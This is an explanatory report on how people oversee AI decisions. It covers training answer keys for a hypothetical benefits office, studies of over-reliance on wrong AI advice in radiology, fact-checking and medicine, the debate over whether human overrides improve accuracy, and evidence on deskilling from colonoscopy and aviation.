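| System | Expert | Rare claims | What a trainee can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 500 | What a sound decision looks like |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | Where the system fails and what an expert notices |
| Right | Wrong | 200 | When an expert's suspicion is misplaced |
| Wrong | Wrong | 100 | What both overlook |

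A trainee who sees only the system's and the expert's answers can't tell the 100 claims that both got wrong from the 500 that both got right. If the trainee instead sees only the system's answers and the correct ones, they can find all 300 of the system's errors but get no example of how an expert would have spotted them.

The scoring matters as much as the feedback. A trainee who correctly predicts every decision on the rare claims and believes all of them would score 100% for prediction and 70% for their own decisions, an average of 85%. A colleague who scores 80% on both would average less, despite being the better caseworker. The office should therefore keep the two scores separate and add a third, the share of the system's errors that the trainee identifies, reported alongside their false alarms. It could also withhold credit for predicting a wrong decision unless the trainee says that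 it is wrong. The trainee who spotted the misread figure would then get full credit for predicting those refusals, while the one who thinks foreign earnings disqualify people would get none.

Parts of this design already appear in the traffic-light lessons by Mozannar and colleagues, which gave feedback on both the person and the AI, and in the paired answers that Marines gave in Klein and Borders' study. Neither study shows that separate answer keys prevent people from absorbing an AI's errors, because the first concerns decisions made with the AI's help and the second involved no AI.

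A direct test would randomly assign recruits to three kinds of practice. One group would predict the system's decisions and see only those decisions. Another would make the same predictions and also see the correct answers. A third would decide the claims themselves and then see the correct answers, but never the system's decisions. All three would then decide new rare claims unaided, once right after training and again some weeks later.

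The main result would be how many of the system's errors each group repeated. If people who saw both answers repeated no more errors than people who had never seen the system's decisions, the objection would be much weaker. If they repeated more, the office would have to weigh that harm against whatever those people had learned about where the system fails.

### When nobody knows the correct answer

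The third key is often missing. If the office wrongly refuses a claimant who never appeals, it may never discover the mistake. The system's own decision is the worst substitute for the missing key, because every undiscovered error is then marked as correct in the training material.

An expert's decision is a better substitute if the expert makes it without seeing the system's. But an expert who has worked alongside the system for years may still have absorbed some of its errors. Suppose the expert is wrong on 20% of rare claims. If those errors are unrelated to the system's, the expert will mark 240 of the 300 system errors as errors, along with 140 correct decisions. If the expert's errors and the system's have a correlation of 0.4, the expert will mark 167 errors and 67 correct decisions. The second answer key looks more trustworthy because 71% of the decisions marked as errors are wrong,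 compared with 63% in the first. But in the second key, 133 system errors are marked correct, more than twice as many as in the first. The SickKids team's advice applies here, so the office could have a few experts who never see the system's decisions write the answer keys.

When experts disagree, the office can show trainees how they split. If three of five experts would approve a claim and two would refuse it, the trainee learns more from seeing which fact divides them than from the majority's answer. The office could score the trainee on finding that fact. Even when the office can't check a whole decision, it can check parts of it, such as whether the system read the payslip correctly or applied the current rule.

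For the remaining claims, trainees should be told that the correct answer is unknown, and their own decisions should not be scored. The office can reduce the number of such claims by investigating some in full. If it investigated 100 rare claims chosen at random, it could expect to confirm about 30 errors, including some that no claimant would have appealed.

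## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong?

Even an overseer who knows the entitlement rules may approve a wrong refusal, because seeing the system's decision can lead them to abandon their own. To measure how often this happens, researchers can ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and ask again. If the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", and people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, there are six possible outcomes:

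| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | They agreed and were right |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person kept a right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person gave up a right answer (over-reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected a correction (under-reliance) |
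| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | They agreed and were wrong |

The last row is awkward to classify. A caseworker who accepts a wrong decision is over-relying on the system by the usual definition, but here the advice changed nothing, because the caseworker had already made the same mistake alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares the traditional count, which includes such cases, with a newer approach that leaves them out. The newer approach comes from Schemmer and colleagues (2023) and uses two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out:

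relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

In plainer words, these are a keep rate and a switch rate. A perfect overseer would score 100% on both.

A person can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Take the overseer from the earlier example, who would get 200 of the 1,000 rare claims wrong alone, with errors unrelated to the system's. On 240 claims the overseer starts out right and the system is wrong, on 140 it is the other way round, and on 60 both are wrong. Suppose the office starts adding a persuasive explanation to each of the system's decisions:

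| | Decision only | Decision and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rate | 75% (180 of 240) | 60% (144 of 240) |
| Switch rate | 50% (70 of 140) | 90% (126 of 140) |
| Errors in final answers | 190 | 170 |
| System's errors caught | 180 of 300 (60%) | 144 of 300 (48%) |

The overseer now makes fewer mistakes but also catches fewer of the system's mistakes. A manager who looked only at accuracy would keep the explanations, even though the lower catch rate is a reason to drop them.

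Both rates require people to answer before seeing the advice, which may change how they treat it. Many experiments therefore compare people who see advice with people who don't, or count how often people agree with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, takes the second approach. It counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so it includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

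### Planted errors in radiology

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

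| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The study compared these results with readings of mammograms that came with correct suggestions, not with radiologists working alone. The drop in accuracy therefore includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from correct ones.

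*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes a cleaner comparison, because nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This is weak evidence that wrong AI advice doesn't affect experts, because each group had only 30 readings and the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were affected.

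### When the advice comes from a language model

A language model can defend a wrong answer in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this could make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

Novices seem vulnerable to wrong AI advice. In a study of 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, according to Life.hu, a Hungarian lifestyle site. The students' confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right. Life.hu does not report the size of the drop in accuracy.

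AI advice can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had missed, some trusted the AI more than themselves, and others gave another reason or none. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

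*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of more than 420 lay people with those of OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini on hard questions in areas such as science, long texts and spotting deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. When they saw the model's two most likely answers before answering, each with a short explanation, they were right 38.3% of the time, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

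The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong, so the figures show only that the suggestions helped unevenly, without measurable harm. People who get only 28% of questions right also have far fewer right answers to lose than a trained caseworker does. The participants' habits are more worrying than their scores, since they tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

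### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI can also help people without telling them its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters 75.1%.

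The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. They showed different groups of raters different parts of its output, with about 72 people in each group. Compared with raters who had no help, the groups performed as follows:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
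| Verdict alone | Better | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

When the AI was right, raters who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw the quotations were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters without help. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it so much when the AI was wrong that there was no clear overall gain. Quotations were the only form of help that clearly improved accuracy across the 280 sentences.

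This is good evidence for withholding the AI's verdict, but the researchers counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, and the quotations it showed raters could still have been relevant and true. Showing raters its evidence might have done more harm if the AI had found the wrong documents.

The advantage also disappeared as raters improved. In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working alone were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's full output now made people less accurate than working alone.

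The keep and switch rates may explain why. In the benefits office, an overseer who would get 200 rare claims wrong alone and sees the persuasive explanations corrects 126 of those errors but abandons 96 right answers, so they make 30 fewer mistakes than they would alone. Suppose training then halves their unaided errors to 100, still unrelated to the system's errors. The system now gives right advice on only 70 of the claims they would get wrong, and wrong advice on 270 of the claims they would get right. At the same keep and switch rates, they correct 63 errors but abandon 108 right answers, so they make 45 more mistakes than they would alone. A better overseer may also be harder to mislead, as the radiology experiments suggest. But unless the keep rate rises enough with skill, advice that reduces a beginner's mistakes will increase an expert's.

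The office could apply this by showing overseers the payslip and the rule the system used, but not its decision. This only works if the system can identify what it used.

### Explanations and warnings

Explanations may not help people reject wrong advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explainable AI, describes a study in which explanations affected how often people switched to correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. This fits the DeepMind results, in which showing people reasoning along with a verdict made them more likely to agree with the verdict, whether or not it was right.

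Overall accuracy can hide this problem. *AutoAnalysis*, an automated review of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found that AI help improved people's performance more when the AI gave an explanation. When an AI is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it will raise their scores. The same effect could be harmful for an overseer, whose job is to catch the cases where the AI is wrong.

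Warnings are easy to add, but the evidence that they work is poor. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's output could mislead them, and those who saw its reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. Every group with AI help got the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a warning did reduce the errors people made after the AI was removed, though it's uncertain by how much.

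### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice should make them less likely to agree with it unthinkingly. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the results of a trial with physicians were less encouraging.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to get an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The physicians worked through written cases drawn from real patients, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4, which has since been superseded. It gave its own analysis and was designed to compare this with the physician's.

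Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

Answering first therefore seems to have hurt performance, but the trial was a poor test of whether it protects people from wrong advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%. With advice that good, people gain more by switching than by keeping their own answers. The trial does give some idea of how often the advice did harm. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases (about 8% of the total) after the physician saw the advice, and rose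 in 52.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than the design intended. Physicians pasted the case and their own answers into the AI together, and its instructions were to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of cases from the AI-second group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three of a comparison physician's diagnoses only 3% of the time. The AI could therefore repeat a physician's mistake back to them as a second opinion. An obvious remedy is for the AI to finish its analysis before it receives the physician's. The benefits office already works this way, because its system decides each claim before an overseer opens it.

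Answering first is still worthwhile for some claims, because the office can't calculate either rate without first answers. Requiring an unaided answer on all 100,000 claims would be slow, but the office could hide the system's decision on the rare claims and a random sample of ordinary ones. This would not remove the influence of past exposure, since people's first answers in Glickman and Sharot's experiment had also moved towards the AI's.

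### When human overrides make things worse

All these remedies assume that the overseer's judgement is worth protecting. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla dispute this in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They say that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two working together. In those cases, they write, having a physician correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

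*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Combining them improved performance when people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone outperformed people.

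The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern for generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It may also overstate the loss, since picking the better performer after seeing the scores favours whichever one got lucky, particularly in small experiments where the two are close. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work by hand.

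On the questions Xu and colleagues used, overriding the model whenever the human raters' majority answer differed from its own would have added about three errors for each one it corrected. The majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. The majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which implies that the model was right and the majority wrong on about 28%.

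An average can conceal large differences between kinds of case, however. Suppose the overseer in the benefits office gets 5% of ordinary claims and 20% of rare ones wrong alone, with errors unrelated to the system's, and overrules the system at every disagreement:

| | Ordinary claims | Rare claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system alone | 1,980 | 300 |
| System's errors the overseer corrects | 1,881 | 240 |
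| Right decisions the overseer overturns | 4,851 | 140 |
| Errors after overrides | 4,950 | 200 |

If the overseer can overrule the system on any claim, the office will make 5,150 errors instead of 2,280. If the overseer can overrule it only on rare claims, the office will make 2,180. The JAMA article's argument is right for this office's ordinary claims but wrong for its rare ones, even though the system is more accurate than the overseer over the whole year.

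Jain and colleagues got a similar result with real raters. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people decided the rest by majority vote, accuracy rose from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's quotations. People can therefore improve on an AI that outperforms them overall, if there is a way to tell which cases to give them.

The AI's confidence won't always provide that. Xu and colleagues tried the same kind of division with GPT-5-mini and improved on the model by only 0.4 points, a gain that could be due to chance. The model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and on questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating them. If experts have shown that the system is weak on claims with a feature the benefits office can check, such as foreign earnings, the office would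 do better to route claims by that feature.

Results from clinical trials are also more mixed than the JAMA essay's conclusion suggests. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students who used a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without it or the model alone. The researchers note that few studies have shown this. In *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, Cohen describes another trial, in which 46 doctors using a chatbot matched the chatbot's own performance on difficult treatment decisions. In Everett's trial, physicians with AI help scored slightly below the AI alone, but the difference was not significant. Physicians in these last two trials did not clearly worsen or improve the AI's performance.

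### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association insists that physicians must stay central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, the association's chief executive, John Whyte, objects that several studies behind the JAMA essay were simulations, not blinded experiments, and that some don't support the essay's thesis. He also cites a February 2026 study in Nature, which found that most patients can't communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' expertise.

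The objection about simulations is fair, because in a written case somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include, which is much of a physician's job. But the objection applies equally to trials in which physicians do well with AI, including Everett's. The Nature study casts doubt on whether an AI could get the relevant information from patients by itself, but it doesn't show that a physician's review makes the AI's conclusion more accurate. The AMA therefore has good reasons to doubt that AI would do as well in a clinic as on paper, but these aren't evidence that physicians improve accuracy by overriding it.

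Emanuel replies that the essay makes a forecast about the next four years, and that ChatGPT appeared less than four years earlier. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it means the essay can't settle whether human overrides lower accuracy now. Both sides also have a stake in the answer. Vinod Khosla is an investor and Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which treats patients online with AI, while the AMA represents physicians.

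Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI helped prompt the essay, accepts that people sometimes make an AI's results worse. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he objects mainly that the essay undervalues what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. That other work may be a good reason to keep physicians, but it doesn't justify letting them overrule a more accurate diagnosis.

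An organisation can answer much of this for its own cases by checking its overrides. When a decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half of them are right. The benefits office could record each override and have an expert decide the claim afresh, without knowing which answer came from the system. If 60 of 100 overrides on foreign earnings were right, they would have removed 60 errors and added 40. If only 20 of 100 were right on ordinary claims, the office should require a second opinion before staff overrule the system on those claims. It might accept a lower share of correct overrides where they turn refusals into payments, because wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful payments.

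Such a policy would need regular review, because both the system and its overseers change. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI's lead over physicians to keep growing, partly because physicians who rely on it will lose their skills. If they are right, a low success rate for overrides could partly result from how the organisation has used the system.

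## Do experienced professionals lose skill when AI assists them?

To show that professionals lose skill when they rely on AI, researchers have to measure how well people work without it before they start using it and again after they have used it for a while. Researchers also need a comparison group that never uses AI, because performance can change for other reasons.

Suppose caseworkers in the benefits office decide a set of test claims unaided just before the system arrives, and a similar set a year later. Caseworkers in a second office, which has no system, do the same:

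| | Right before | Right a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with the system | 80% | 74% | −6 points |
| Office without it | 80% | 77% | −3 points |

The first office lost 6 points and the second lost 3, so only 3 of the first office's 6 could be due to the system. Both offices may have lost the other 3 because the second set of claims was harder. A manager who saw only the first office's figures would blame the system for all 6 points. The main studies of deskilling by AI concern colonoscopy, and none of them has a comparison group like the second office.

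### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the patient's large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Adenomas, one kind of polyp, can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. AI tools analyse the video and mark anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

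The detection rate is the share of all patients in whom the endoscopist finds an adenoma. It doesn't show how many of the patients with adenomas were identified, because nobody knows how many had one that the endoscopist missed. Suppose 40% of patients have an adenoma. An endoscopist with a detection rate of 28.4% has found one in 71% of those patients. If the rate drops to 22.4%, the endoscopist may now be finding one in only 56% of them. But the rate would drop by the same amount with no loss of skill if only 31.5% of the new patients had an adenoma.

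Those two rates come from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the roughly three months before the tool arrived with examinations on AI-off days in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give endoscopists time to get used to the tool.

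| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists found adenomas in 145 of the 648 later patients; at the old rate, they would have found them in about 184. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex and for which endoscopist examined them. Detection fell at all four centres, and only four of the 19 endoscopists improved. Each of the 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

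Budzyń and colleagues think the result also casts doubt on earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. After AI was introduced, it appeared to raise the endoscopists' detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%, but their rate before its introduction was higher than both. If the same thing happened in the trials, AI looked good partly because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, finds this hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had already used AI.

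### Other explanations for the fall

The 25.3% detection rate with AI also gives reason to doubt that deskilling occurred. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If nothing else had changed at the Polish centres, detection with AI should have been around 36%, so something seems to have lowered it on AI days too. Endoscopists could have become less careful on all days, or the patients could have changed.

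The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones (a median of 59 instead of 62), and more of them were men (45% instead of 38%). Younger patients are less likely to have an adenoma and men are more likely to, and the researchers adjusted for both. They could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded, and for 37% of the patients they didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether all the later patients in the group without AI were randomly assigned to it.

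A heavier workload is a less convincing explanation for the lower detection rate than it first appears. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and suggested that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, freeing the centres to take more people from the waiting list. The endoscopists' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did. The suspension is still a problem for the study, because patients from the waiting list may differ from earlier patients.

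Zhou also regrets that the study has no withdrawal times. Endoscopists inspect the bowel mainly while drawing the camera back out, and those who take longer tend to find more. If they had begun to hurry on days without AI, detection would fall even if their ability to spot abnormalities were unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records and list the missing times among their study's limitations.

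The study's other measures give weaker support. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, and endoscopists found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. Any additional growths they missed were probably mostly the less dangerous ones, but there were too few advanced adenomas and cancers to be sure.

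The fall was uneven. The rate for the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a smaller change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, since a centre that does unusually well for three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever else happens. This could explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but not why they fell at all four.

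The researchers describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and say that trials must now establish whether the effect is real. Their comments appear in a reply published with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that using medical AI makes clinicians perform worse without it and found only this study, so the same concern in radiology and pathology is still based on argument and on experiments in which the AI was present.

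### Two studies without a decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre put AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. After matching similar patients, the researchers had 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises when an examination finds an adenoma and falls slightly when it doesn't. A lasting decline in detection therefore shows as a downward slope.

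No such decline occurred in the rooms without AI. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved even when working without it, and those who had started below 25% showed no clear change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, concludes that good endoscopists can learn from the AI. These endoscopists may have done so, but they could also have improved over the three years for other reasons, and the study has no group that went without AI throughout. A larger gain from experience could hide a small loss from relying on AI. The editorial also notes that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI system.

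A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, endoscopists working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. A difference that large could also mean that more patients with cancer ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. Either way, the result concerns how endoscopists perform with AI switched on, not whether using it erodes their skill. But it does show that the detection rate can stay steady while the kinds of growths people find change.

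The Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had a cleaner sequence. Thirteen endoscopists at three clinics worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again, for a total of 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study, so the two results don't come from rival camps. The Norwegian measure was the percentage of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

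| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six endoscopists with over 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The less experienced endoscopists kept little, if any, of their gain. Their average stayed above its starting level partly because three of the seven, who had lower rates than the group as a whole, did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. After adjusting for who did each examination, the researchers found that the odds of finding a polyp were only 3% higher than at the start, a difference well within chance.

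### Why the results might differ

The three studies differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all very experienced | Novices excluded | 13, with mixed experience |
| When they worked without AI | On days between AI days | While other rooms had AI | After AI had gone |
| Length of study | Six months | Three years | Three and a half years |
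| What counted as a find | Any adenoma | Any adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Endoscopists who never used AI | None | None | None |
| Detection without AI | Fell | Steady or better | No clear change |

Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the harm may fade once the AI is gone. This explanation fits those two studies but does not easily explain the Japanese one, where AI was also still in use and detection did not fall.

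The choice of measure may explain more of the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. In Poland, doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, so any extra misses were probably mostly small growths. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would not include those misses.

It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, in which case they would have had little reason to get worse when it was taken away. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, partly because of its sound signal.

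The Norwegian and Polish results may not conflict. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, and the Polish interval runs from a fall of 10.5 points to a fall of 1.6. A true fall of 3 points would be compatible with both, setting aside the difference in what the studies measured.

Settling the question would take a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers need about 820 examinations before and 820 after. To also show that the fall is bigger than any change among endoscopists who never used AI, they need about 1,700 examinations in each of four groups, or 6,800 in total. Even these numbers may be too low, because they assume that all examinations are independent, and those by the same endoscopist are not.

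### Lost skill or lowered attention

Unaided performance can fall because people have lost a skill or because they have stopped trying as hard. Only the first is deskilling as defined here, and the Polish figures don't fit it well. In the three months after the AI was introduced, the endoscopists did 648 colonoscopies without it, 82% as many as in the three months before, so they were still getting regular practice. Osmani asked whether people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months or had just changed their habits.

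Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is also mainly about attention. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and another in which people reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. As Zhou notes, the first experiment recorded eye movements with AI on, so it doesn't show that the endoscopists' eyes kept moving less once it was off.

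Van de Sande and colleagues have a more hopeful interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort watching each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining, including its blind spots. They say the Polish study shows that this is already happening, but the study can't establish that because it measured none of the skills the endoscopists might have been practising instead. Reallocation would also do little to help endoscopists spot polyps when the AI is off.

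Attention should recover faster than skill, so researchers could test which one endoscopists had lost by telling them, on some days without AI, that a colleague would review the video. If detection returned to 28% that same day, the endoscopists had kept their skill. If detection took weeks of unaided work to recover, they had probably lost some skill. The Norwegian trial's average for its last phase can't separate these explanations, because it would hide a dip that lasted for only the first 20 examinations.

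The benefits office could apply a similar test, since the catch rate alone doesn't show whether a caseworker's errors come from inattention or a lack of skill. A caseworker who overlooks foreign earnings in routine files but works them out correctly in an announced exam has a problem with attention. If the caseworker gets them wrong in the exam too, they have lost the skill or never had it.

### Which skills fade fastest

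Pilots provide better evidence of what happens when people stop practising. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at the mental part of the job, including recalling procedures, keeping track of remaining steps, picturing where the aircraft is, calculating in their heads and recognising that something is wrong. Casner and colleagues conclude that well-learned hand-eye skills last with occasional practice, while cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people learned them.

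Automation now does much of the flying on airliners. To see how this had affected pilots' skills, Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. In one condition, the pilots flew by hand without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised this. Yet on the arrival, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments. They missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet, and overall did not do significantly worse than when using the autopilot.

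In another condition, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it automatically. They had to work out where they were and what came next. All 16 had trained thoroughly in this method, but none still practised it. Nearly all tuned the first beacon correctly and flew to it, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. The researchers also introduced instrument failures after secretly disabling the warnings for them, and here too the pilots had more trouble than with handling the controls.

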